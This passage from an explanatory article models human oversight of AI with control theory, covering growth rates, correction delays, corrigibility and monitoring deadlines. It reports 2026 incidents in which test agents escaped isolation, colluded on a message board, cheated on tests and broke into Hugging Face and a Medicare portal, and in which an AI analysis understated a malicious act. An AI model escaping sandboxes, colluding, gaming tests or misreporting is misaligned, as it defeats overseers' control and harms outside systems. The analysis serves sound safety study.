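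| Visibility | Superintelligent reasoning is too complex to follow | Developers can record all of a model's internal activity | Share of deliberately planted faults that overseers find |
| Corrective force | Competition and escaped copies put AI out of reach | Retraining, steering and shutdown can counter every kind of drift | Largest deviation that overseers have reversed in tests |
| The AI's own conduct | AI resists or deceives its overseers | Well-aligned AI accepts correction and helps with it | How often AI systems evade, accept or assist corrections |

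## Whether human control is unstable at all, and how fast it would be lost

Researchers disagree even about the sign of the growth rate p. Supporters of continuous correction and sceptics about lasting control both expect human control to decay without upkeep. Others think the state in which people can correct AI is stable, or that developers can make it stable. In the simple model, p would then be negative, so a small deviation would shrink by itself and overseers could respond late and clumsily without losing control.

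### A basin of attraction

The best-known version of this view comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing and leaves them in effective control. Accepting an off switch is only part of this. He argues that a "broad basin of attraction" surrounds corrigibility. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system moves to the same resting state, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom.

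Christiano's argument depends on what kind of successor an AI system would build. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted idea of what people want would persist or get worse. A corrigible system would instead prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so errors should shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas pessimists imagine walking along a balance beam.

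Christiano makes this claim about the "act-based" agents he proposes, which care about what the overseer wants at the moment of each action. Such an agent switches off when told to because the overseer wants it to. Predicting that people don't want their AI to lie to them takes little knowledge of human values, and he expects more capable systems to predict this better. He does not make the claim about an AI that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term goals, since it would become their adversary if its goals differed even slightly from theirs.

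The simple model can represent the basin if the AI supplies some correction of its own. Suppose that its help has strength h near the set-point and fades to nothing as the deviation approaches 1. Without human correction or disturbances, the equation for deviations up to 1 is

dx/dt = p·x − h·(1 − x)·x

If an uncorrected deviation doubles every six months and h is 0.3 per month, deviations below about 0.62 shrink and larger ones grow. If p doubles, that threshold falls to 0.23, and if p exceeds h, every deviation grows. The equation shows that a system can have both a stable centre and a point of no return, but it is an invented illustration, and nobody has measured h.

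A real AI system can also drift in many directions, and a linear system is unstable if deviations grow in even one of them. A basin therefore needs some reason for errors of every kind to shrink. Christiano suggests that the AI's own aim of being what its overseers want could in principle correct them all. He concedes that some small changes to an AI's mind would still take it out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned in training does not protect against failures of the learning itself.

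### Whether testing would find the edge

Christiano responds to an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, so the AI would not treat it as a principle to reconsider.

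Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts the idea of a basin but doubts that ordinary training leads into it. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because AI systems trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences won't automatically become corrigible. If they did this, an almost-corrigible system would help them make it more corrigible. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, add that the default path leads toward loss of control, since power is useful for almost any goal other than corrigibility. On their account, p is positive today and a particular design could make it negative.

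In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) thinks the basin picture hides the hard part. He compares AI developers to engineers who must promise that a new kind of cargo ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. They soon fix every leak they find on the lake. Most of the remaining work is predicting how the ocean differs from the lake, which requires a theory of waves, salt and rust.

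The equivalent of the storm comes after an AI system has helped with perhaps ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen gives human examples of goals that come to light only at that stage. People discover ambitions when they first become achievable, and they drop habits that pleased their teachers once they examine them. Developers can train away a worrying sign in an AI, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test. They will therefore stop seeing problems before they have fixed them all. Gillen considers this route to corrigible AI "near guaranteed to fail".

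One reader who disagreed with Gillen asked why an AI couldn't report problems as it began to notice them. Gillen conceded that it could when the change is gradual, such as when an AI slowly comes to know more than its overseer, but expects many changes of mind to happen too quickly for this. Another reader suggested starting with low-risk tests, as a ship's sea trials might begin with half an hour on a calm day. Gillen answered that nobody yet has the theory to extrapolate from safe tests to unsafe conditions. The same reader expected the AI to do more of the correcting as it became more capable. Gillen thinks the AI wouldn't correct the dangerous errors, because they are in goals it would still endorse after reflection.

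Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects the training methods that Christiano proposed but tries to rescue the kind of agent he proposed. A person may refuse to trick someone honest whom they admire into approving of them, because they already imagine that person disapproving of the trick. An AI might similarly judge its plans by an internal model of its supervisor. Byrnes names two problems with this and has no solution to either. First, the AI would need billions or trillions of such judgements, far too many for real people to make, and its model of the supervisor might drift away from the real one. Second, the model would offer no basis for judging a plan that used science the supervisor had never heard of.

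Christiano offers an informal argument rather than a proof, and Gillen's estimate comes from imagining how various designs could go wrong, not from measurements. Gillen's objection still limits what developers can conclude from good test results. If deviations shrink in the laboratory, that is evidence about p under laboratory conditions, but the basin's edge may lie in conditions the developers have not tried.

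### Designing AI to accept shutdown

Some developers plan to explicitly require their models to accept correction. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

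Such a rule requires less than Christiano's corrigibility. An AI that obeys it won't weaken the overseers' corrections, so in the simple model it leaves the gain k unchanged. Obedience doesn't make p negative, though, because a deviation can grow even if the AI doesn't resist correction. For example, a hospital might come to depend so heavily on an obedient system that nobody dares to switch it off. Writing the rule also doesn't ensure that a trained model will follow it in unfamiliar conditions, which is Gillen's worry.

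### Control as maintenance

Control could also be stable in a less comforting way, like the temperature of a house in winter. If the heating weakens, the house settles at a lower temperature, and if it stops, the house becomes as cold as the air outside. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe alignment in much this way, as something people must keep maintaining. With A for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V for the human effort that goes into steering and verification, their equation is

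dA/dt = V·(1 − A) − η·Δm·A

Here Δm is the "measurability gap". It is the share of tasks that AI agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share whose results people can afford to check, and it counts only when positive. The factor η sets how quickly this gap erodes alignment, so η·Δm is the drift pressure. (Catalini and colleagues write τ for A and T for V.)

If effort and drift pressure stay constant, alignment settles at

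A* = V / (V + η·Δm)

This is a theorem about the equation, and nobody has measured η. Catalini and colleagues illustrate it with efforts of 0.1 and 0.5, where 1 would be all available human time. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, alignment settles at 0.20 for the lower effort and 0.56 for the higher. Widening the gap to 0.8 lowers these levels to 0.11 and 0.38. Keeping alignment at 0.9 requires effort nine times the drift pressure, which is impossible once the pressure exceeds about 0.11, because effort cannot exceed 1.

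One can compare this with the simple model by treating the shortfall 1 − A as the deviation x. The equation becomes

dx/dt = η·Δm − (V + η·Δm)·x

In the verification model, the drift pressure acts as a steady push, like the disturbance w, and the plant's own growth rate, −η·Δm, is negative. When people reduce their effort, the shortfall therefore rises somewhat and then levels off. In an unstable plant, it keeps growing once effort falls below a threshold. In the table below, the unstable plant has a doubling time of six months, a steady disturbance of 0.05 per month and a gain of 0.3 per month at full effort. The verification model has a drift pressure of 0.4 and an effort of 0.5.

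| Remaining effort | Deviation in the unstable model | Shortfall in the verification model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Three quarters | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Half | 1.45 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 11 | 0.67 |
| 35% | grows without limit | 0.70 |

The two models also differ in how a complete loss of oversight would look at first. In the verification model with no effort, alignment decays exponentially, halving every 1.7 units of time at a drift pressure of 0.4. It falls fastest at the beginning, when people are most likely to notice, whereas an unstable system that starts close to balance loses very little early on.

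Catalini and colleagues nevertheless call the present arrangement, with humans in the loop, "dynamically unstable". They use the phrase more loosely than engineers do. The equations in their core model all have stable resting points when the inputs are fixed. They describe a resting point that keeps moving because growing computing power lets agents do more tasks, which widens the gap.

Human expertise may shrink at the same time. Catalini and colleagues assume that people gain experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and that this experience fades at some rate. Experience levels off at the total time spent on both, divided by that rate. In an invented example, experience fades by 5% a year, and people spend 0.4 of their time on routine work and 0.1 on practice. If AI cuts the routine work to 0.1, experience eventually falls from 10 to 4. The model makes the cost of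 checking a task inversely proportional to experience, so checking becomes two and a half times as expensive. The decline would take decades, but more practice could offset it.

Whenever experts correct an AI system, they also leave a record that developers can use to train the next one. Verification that keeps current systems aligned may therefore widen the gap later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse" but leave it out of their core equations to keep them solvable.

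The verification model would have a point of collapse if losing alignment reduced the effort that restores it. Suppose, as an invented variation, that AI systems do the checking and their effort is proportional to their own alignment, so V becomes v·A. Alignment then settles at 1 − η·Δm/v as long as v exceeds the drift pressure. If v is at or below the drift pressure, alignment falls to zero, whereas the original equation still gives 0.5 when V equals the drift pressure.

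### When AI progress feeds on itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out when the loop of recursive self-improvement amplifies progress and when its effects fade. The central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people that each infected person goes on to infect:

R = χ·a / σ

Burtsev measures capability by how much cheaper AI makes a fixed set of research tasks. The recursive gain a is the extra research productivity that each unit of capability could produce, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after evaluation, integration and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. For example, with a = 3, σ = 1 and χ = 0.5, R is 1.5. If slower human review cuts χ to 0.3, R falls to 0.9.

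Burtsev proves that a small extra gain grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. How fast it grows depends on the length of a development cycle, τ_dev, which runs from an improvement in capability to the moment it returns as more productive research. (Burtsev writes plain τ, but this is a different interval from the delay before an overseer's correction takes effect.) The growth rate λ solves

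λ + s = s·R·e^(−λ·τ_dev)

where s is the rate at which rising difficulty alone would wear away an extra gain. As research speeds up, s increases and the growth rate approaches its limit of ln R / τ_dev. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 0.068 per month, a doubling time of about ten months. At s = 1 per month the doubling time is about 12 months, and at s = 0.1 it is about 25. More computing power or more researchers can bring the system closer to the limit, but only a higher R or a shorter cycle changes the limit itself.

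Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that R exceeds 1. A large research effort can produce rapid progress while R is low, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration. Telling the two cases apart would require estimating a, χ and σ across successive cycles, which nobody has yet done for a real laboratory.

Self-amplifying progress may also run out. In one of Burtsev's examples, capability (here x) runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current research methods, and σ rises as 2/(1 − x). If the realized gain χ·a stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and restart the process.

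Burtsev's model also covers several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose two of them each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. Together they have an R of 1.1, though the proof assumes that advances spread without delay. The industry could therefore be self-amplifying even if a regulator found that every laboratory was below the threshold.

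If progress is faster than exponential, the growth rate rises over time. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove that a capability I would become infinite in a finite time if its speed of improvement is at least a constant times I^q, with q greater than 1. With q = 2 and the same initial rate as in the six-month example, this happens within nine months, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and they derive ceilings from limits on power, cooling and data transfer. They also treat power caps and compulsory evaluations as controls that can keep growth within a bound. To estimate q, they suggest plotting the speed of improvement against capability on logarithmic scales and measuring the slope.

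### Measured speeds

The best measurements are of AI capability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, put the doubling time at about four months for models released since 2023.

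*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures how well AI models and human experts choose experiments and draw conclusions, a skill closer to Burtsev's loop. They worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of 24 experts on each task, meaning it needed less than half as much computing power for experiments. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result bears mainly on Burtsev's gain a, and does not show how much of the benefit reaches the next model.

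Both figures describe how quickly AI systems get better at useful work, whereas p describes how quickly people lose the ability to correct those systems. A model that chooses experiments well can speed up work on monitors as easily as work on its successor, so a three-month doubling in research skill doesn't imply that people are losing control at the same rate.

One possible link is to treat the deviation as the ratio of what AI agents do to what overseers can check. If what agents do doubles every four months and what overseers can check doubles every twelve, the ratio doubles every six months, as in the running example. If both grow at the same rate, p is zero, and if what overseers can check grows faster, p is negative. Researchers have measured something like the growth rate of what agents do, but not of what overseers can check, so the sign of p is still unknown.

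Misalignment passing from one AI generation to the next would be another link. By analogy with Burtsev's reproduction number for capability, misalignment could have its own reproduction number. If each generation ended up with 1.2 times the misalignment of the one that helped build it, and a generation took six months, misalignment would double in about 23 months. If the number were 0.8, misalignment would die away. Christiano in effect predicts a number below 1 for corrigible systems. The number for misalignment could stay below 1 even if R for capability were far above 1.

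To estimate p directly, developers could keep a set of monitors and restrictions unchanged and test successive models against them. If the share of harmful actions that got through kept rising in proportion to its own size, that would be evidence of a positive p for that measure of control. Two models wouldn't be enough, because a constant disturbance and an unstable system can produce the same initial increase. The tests would also miss a model that behaved well only because it recognized them. A reliable estimate of p would help determine how much delay overseers can allow.

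### The brake of experiments and permissions

Slow experiments would delay any loss of control that depended on new physical discoveries. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026) derives a limit on how much intelligence alone can shorten this delay. Its simulated agents pick the best available hypothesis with probability b and otherwise pick at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the next test succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)·r.

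For r = 0.1, an agent with b = 0.9 succeeds on 91% of its tests and one with b = 0.1 on 19%, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches but can't exceed nine, the ratio of the two values of b. This is a theorem about agents that choose from the same hypotheses and need the same time for each test. In the simulations, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 9 units of time when a test took one unit, and 902 when a test took 100.

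Requiring authorization slowed the more intelligent agents disproportionately. In a digital setting, a superintelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as a regular one when no authorization was required, but only 2.8 times as fast when 10 of the 100 possible advances needed permission. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission made up most of its total time. Waiting added proportionally less to the regular agent's time because that agent was already slow.

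Slow experiments would also lengthen Burtsev's development cycle. If R stays at 1.5, lengthening the cycle from six months to twelve raises the shortest possible doubling time from about ten months to about twenty. But the delay is shorter for software, and TasteVal suggests that AI systems already need less computing power for experiments than human experts do.

The delay also does not protect people from an AI system that can take over something dangerous that already exists, because the system would have nothing left to discover. Authorizations help only if the AI cannot forge them or steal the credentials. For digital systems, where the brake is weakest, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* recommends adding physical steps. For example, a company could require a person to turn a key on a separate device before an agent's most consequential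 commands take effect.

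## How late a correction can come

If human control is unstable, overseers who notice every problem and always push in the right direction can still lose it, because their corrections may arrive too late. The delay τ runs from the start of a deviation to when a correction takes effect, including the time people need to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. How much delay they can tolerate depends on the growth rate p.

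### The simplest limit

Suppose that overseers push back in proportion to the deviation, as before, but each push takes effect only after a delay τ. The simple model becomes

dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

where x(t − τ) is the deviation as it was a time τ ago. Without delay, any gain k above p works. With delay, too high a gain also fails, because overseers go on correcting a deviation that has already gone. They push x past the set-point, notice this late, and then push it back too far.

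At the highest gain that still works, these swings neither grow nor shrink, so x follows a wave of constant height, x = cos(ω·t), where ω is the speed of the swings. Putting this wave into the equation gives two conditions:

p = k·cos(ω·τ)

ω = k·sin(ω·τ)

Dividing the lower one by the upper one, and writing θ for ω·τ, gives

tan θ / θ = 1 / (p·τ)

For angles between zero and a right angle, tan θ is always larger than θ, so this has a solution only if p·τ is less than 1. The highest stabilizing gain is then p/cos θ. As p·τ approaches 1, θ shrinks to zero and the highest gain falls to p, which is also the lowest, so no stabilizing gain remains. This proves that a gain can stabilize this equation only if τ is less than 1/p, or about 1.44 doubling times.

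Delay makes control worse long before it reaches that limit. The table below uses the earlier example, with a deviation that doubles every six months and a steady disturbance of 0.05 per month.

| Delay | Highest gain that works (per month) | Level above which the deviation settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 months | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 6 months | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 8 months | 0.13 | 3.5 |
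| 9 months | none | it never settles |

A gain of 0.3 works only if the delay is shorter than about 4.2 months. A gain of 0.12 works with a delay of up to 8.4 months, but the deviation settles at about 11. Overseers who respond slowly must therefore also respond weakly and accept a larger deviation.

### What better controllers can add

A controller that reacts only to the size of the deviation is crude. A better one could also use the trend, or past measurements and corrections. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved a limit on how much this can help. The delay margin is the largest added delay that a loop tolerates while also remaining stable at every shorter delay. For a plant with a growth rate p, no linear, fixed controller has a delay margin above 2/p, or about 2.9 doubling times. Linear means that doubling the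 measurements doubles the response, and fixed means that the controller's rule never changes.

Controllers can come arbitrarily close to the bound if the plant has only one unstable direction and corrections never start by moving it the wrong way. The simple model meets both conditions. But Middleton and Miller warn that their near-optimal controller is not practical. In their worked example, controllers of this kind had very little room for error in the gain.

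Balancing a stick by eye typically involves a delay of about 0.3 seconds, according to Leong and Doyle. Under the bound, no fixed linear controller with a delay margin that long could balance an idealized stick shorter than about 22 centimetres. The bound does not strictly apply to people, because they are not fixed linear controllers.

The bound is lower when a correction starts by making things worse. Engineers describe this wrong-way response with a rate z, called an unstable zero. If z is larger than p, the bound becomes 2/p − 2/z, which equals 1/p when z is twice p and approaches zero as z approaches p. By analogy, a developer that withdraws a closely monitored model may at first push its users toward one that nobody monitors.

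For plants that are unstable in several directions, the fastest-growing direction gives an upper bound on the delay, but Middleton and Miller suspect that the true limit is lower. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist describe the general problem as unsolved in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018). If AI systems can drift in many ways at once, 2/p may overstate how late a correction can come.

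If p is zero or negative, there is no such bound. Middleton and Miller prove that overseers of a neutral plant (p = 0) can tolerate any delay if they respond gently enough. A stable plant (p < 0) stays stable without correction.

The bound also disappears if the controller can change its rule over time. *Stabilization in the Presence of an Uncertain Arbitrarily Large Delay* (Miller and Davison, 2005) proved that, for any upper limit on the delay, a controller whose rule changes on a repeating schedule can stabilize the plant without knowing the exact delay. *Stabilizing any SISO LTI plant with an arbitrarily large unknown delay* (Gaudette and Miller, 2013) extended this to plants whose response to corrections is also poorly known, using a nonlinear controller that changes over time. Human institutions are closer to these controllers than to fixed ones, because they can investigate, wait for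 results and change their methods.

These theorems guarantee that the deviation x will eventually come under control, but not that it will stay small until then. Before the first correction takes effect, x grows by a factor of e^(p·τ) under any controller. Overseers can recover only if x has stayed inside the recoverable region.

### Knowing the delay exactly

Overseers who know the delay can aim at where the deviation will be when their correction arrives, as a hunter aims ahead of a flying bird. In the simple model, the forecast is

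x(t + τ) = e^(p·τ)·x(t) + the effect of corrections already on their way

If the controller responds to this forecast instead of the latest measurement, the loop behaves as it would without delay, once the first correction has arrived. Mazenc and Malisoff note in *New Prediction Approach for Stabilizing Time-Varying Systems under Time-Varying Input Delay* that standard prediction can compensate for any constant delay.

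A fixed linear controller can also stabilize a system at some known delays beyond the theoretical bound. *A closed-loop LTI SISO system with an unstable open-loop plant* (2017) demonstrates loops that are stable at short delays, unstable at medium ones and stable again at some delays beyond that bound. Middleton and Miller's theorem requires stability at every shorter delay too, so these loops don't contradict it. In such a loop, overseers who became somewhat faster without changing their rule could lose control.

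Forecasting amplifies measurement errors, because the formula multiplies them by e^(p·τ) along with the deviation itself. If x doubles every six months and the delay is a year, a measurement that is wrong by 0.1 makes the forecast wrong by 0.4. An error in the growth rate also makes the forecast wrong. If x really doubles every five months, it grows 5.3-fold in that year instead of fourfold, and the correction will be about a quarter too small.

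Leong and Doyle prove that no fixed linear controller can avoid this amplification. Any such controller enlarges measurement errors by a factor of at least e^(p·τ) when they vary at the worst frequency for the loop. This bound equals 2^(τ/T), so it doubles with each doubling time of delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it is 2.6 for an idealized one-metre stick and 6.6 for a 25-centimetre one. A delay of ten doubling times would multiply such errors by more than a thousand, so overseers would need extraordinarily good measurements to use the forecast at all.

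### A slow case and a fast case

If a deviation in the slow loop doubles every three months, the simplest limit, 1/p, is about 4.3 months, and the 2/p bound is about 8.7 months. Developers who take three months to trace a fault, retrain the model and release the new version are within both limits, but their gain must be between 0.23 and 0.39 per month. If they wait nine months for the next generation of models, they exceed both limits.

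If a deviation among AI agents at work doubles every hour, the simplest limit falls to about 87 minutes and the bound to just under three hours. A team that goes home for eight hours returns to a deviation 256 times as large, unless it reached its maximum size first.

Both limits assume that p stays constant. If AI progress accelerates further progress, p may rise, and a once harmless delay can become fatal even if the overseers are no slower. In an invented example, p·τ starts at 0.2, p doubles every year and τ stays the same. The table applies the constant-p results to each year, which is a reasonable approximation if p changes little within one delay.

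| Time | p·τ | Highest gain that works, as a multiple of p | Lowest possible worst-case amplification of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2.3 years | 1 | none | 2.7 |
| 3.3 years | 2 | none | 7.4 |

The simplest controller fails after about 2.3 years, and a year later the delay reaches the bound for all fixed linear controllers. For the first year or so, overseers would have little reason to worry, since many different gains still work. Halving the delay once would gain them exactly one year, so they would have to halve it every year to stay where they started.

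### Delays on record

Two incidents at OpenAI show how long real corrections took in 2026. In the better-documented one, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in what it intended to be an isolated environment. Agents got out to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the times of the main events, many to the minute.

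The other began when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | |
| First confirmed leak of data to the alert that started OpenAI's response | 8 days 7 hours |
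| That alert to the first stopped test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First confirmed leak to OpenAI informing Hugging Face | about 9 days |
| **Medicare portal** | |
| Breach to OpenAI's security team recording it | up to 54 days |
| Record to OpenAI's email to the agency | at least 29 days |
| Email to the agency's staff first seeing it | almost 36 hours |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office learning of it | 9 days |

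Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity on its own systems, and OpenAI connected the two events only on July 20. It found the Medicare breach later, in a review of billions of past agent runs. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and conceded that it should have responded better.

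Most of the delay came before anyone decided to act. On June 27, two weeks before the first leak from Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test, who were passing messages on an improvised message board and using it to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal team had seen an agent using the message board a month before that. OpenAI had a working sensor and could have stopped the test, but nobody acted on the warnings in time.

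Leong and Doyle describe a simple demonstration of the same point. A hand shaken in front of a still head looks blurred, but a still hand looks much sharper when the head shakes at the same speed. The same eye muscles track the hand in both cases, but a fast reflex controls them when the head moves, and slower visual processing controls them when the hand moves. Stronger muscles wouldn't reduce the blur. By analogy, a better off switch wouldn't help if the decision to use it takes weeks.

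The deviation grew quickly in the meantime. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research found in transcripts from July 7 to 13. One agent set up a new message board on July 8, and more than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

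If "a few hours" means three to six, the number of agents posting doubled every half-hour to an hour at first. This is a rough estimate of how fast the behaviour spread, and the number of agents posting in a test is only one possible measure of x. By this measure, the fast case above is realistic, and a delay of eight and a half days was about 70 times the 2/p bound for a one-hour doubling time. Growth could not have stayed that fast for long, because the number of agents was limited.

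A late correction in the fast loop can also disturb the slow loop. The agents that set up the new message board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents could still use the earlier board and reach the internet. The model may have learned in training some of the behavior OpenAI later tried to stop.

OpenAI has since set itself much shorter targets. It is expanding automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. If the staff on call cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

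An hour would be just short enough for the fast case. With a one-hour doubling time, it gives a p·τ of 0.69 and leaves 27 minutes for the monitor to flag the problem and the pause to take effect. However, these times are goals, and the measured time from alert to first stop in July was five and a half hours.

Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are longer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, allows two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

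These deadlines are short for the slow loop. If a deviation doubles every three months, a 15-day wait adds only about 0.11 to p·τ. But the deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit how long it can go unnoticed. A 15-day clock that started when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach would have run out two weeks before its email, but up to 54 days had already passed by then. Someone also has to read a report and act on it before anything is corrected.

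### Pausing between steps

One could reply that an AI system, unlike a falling stick, can be paused. Developers could run it for one step, check it for as long as they like and continue only after correcting whatever they found.

Pausing the system for checks works very well in the simple model. Suppose that a deviation doubles every six months of running time, and that the system pauses after each month of running. The deviation grows by 12% in each running month, so overseers can prevent it from growing overall if they remove at least 11% of it in each pause. A check can take a day or a year without affecting stability, because the deviation does not grow during a pause. But if each check takes two months, the system is idle two-thirds of the time.

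Scheduled pauses also have an advantage over pauses triggered by an alarm, because nobody has to notice anything first. On June 27, the staff on call had to decide whether to pause after an alert, and they let the test continue. A scheduled pause would have happened whatever they thought of the alert, but it would have helped only if the check that followed found the problem.

The pause also has to stop everything that makes x grow. After agents overloaded and disabled an internal software service on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, in the time zone OpenAI's report uses, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. The pause had removed particular weaknesses without changing the agents' tendency to look for others.

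Even OpenAI's later and much more thorough shutdown took several days. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down. On July 29, OpenAI found one little-used version still running and shut it down. Material that agents leave behind can also outlast a pause. On July 19, agents running on another model found material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service. A developer that pauses a model therefore has to find every copy of it and clean up what it left on other computers.

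Rivals are a harder problem, because a developer cannot pause them. If x describes how far people have lost control of AI as a whole, it keeps growing while one company checks its own system. Suppose its rivals alone would make x double every 12 months. It would then grow by 41% during a six-month pause, and more during a longer one. The delay therefore matters again, although p is smaller than it would be if nobody paused. A coordinated pause would avoid this if everyone whose work contributes to x took part.

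Finally, pausing gives overseers time but does not improve their ability to detect deviation. Any part they consistently overlook keeps growing whenever the system runs. OpenAI's responders had seen the message board in June and investigated the disabled service in July, but when the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize how important the communication between agents was.

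The outside investigation also shows how much work a check can take. According to the full report, as quoted by readers of the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation*, METR first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and OpenAI invited it back twice to examine more data. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to study roughly a week of activity. Most of the AI analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. METR judged one AI-written analysis substantially misleading because it failed to say clearly that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive, but found no specific evidence that the analysis model had done this on purpose. A longer pause would have given the investigators more time to read transcripts themselves, but if they had still relied on the same model's judgement, they could have repeated its mistake.

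## How quickly and how much overseers must respond

Pausing gives investigators time, but most corrections have to work while AI systems keep running. Whether those corrections succeed depends on how fast a change overseers can keep up with and how much information they receive, and engineers have proved a limit on each.

### Bode's integral

Disturbances vary at different speeds. A regulator may lose experienced staff over several years, while attacks on a company's agents may rise and fall within weeks. Engineers describe the speed of a variation by its frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the length of one full cycle. A loop's sensitivity S(ω) is the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω with feedback, divided by its effect without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that feedback halves the effect, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it.

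No controller can make the sensitivity small at every frequency. The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that, for a stable plant,

∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. For a plant with one unstable direction, the result is

∫ ln S(ω) dω = π·p

The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them. In a stable plant, any reduction at some frequencies therefore comes with an equal enlargement at others. Instability adds a fixed extra amount of enlargement, π·p, where p becomes the sum of the growth rates if the plant is unstable in several directions. Both equations are theorems about linear, fixed controllers whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" because a designer can move it between frequencies but not eliminate it.

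The simple model shows how delay affects which disturbances feedback enlarges, and by how much. Suppose that a deviation doubles every six months and the gain is 0.3 per month. Feedback then reduces the effect of a steady disturbance to 0.63 of what it would otherwise be, whether corrections take one month or three. With a one-month delay, feedback enlarges disturbances by at most 1.4 times, and this happens when they cycle about every eight months. With a three-month delay, the maximum is 3.8 times, for cycles of about 18 months. The integral is 0.36 per month in both cases, but the longer delay concentrates the enlargement in a narrower range of frequencies. By analogy, a regulator could make waves of incidents worse if its restrictions always took effect in the lull after a wave and lapsed just before the next one.

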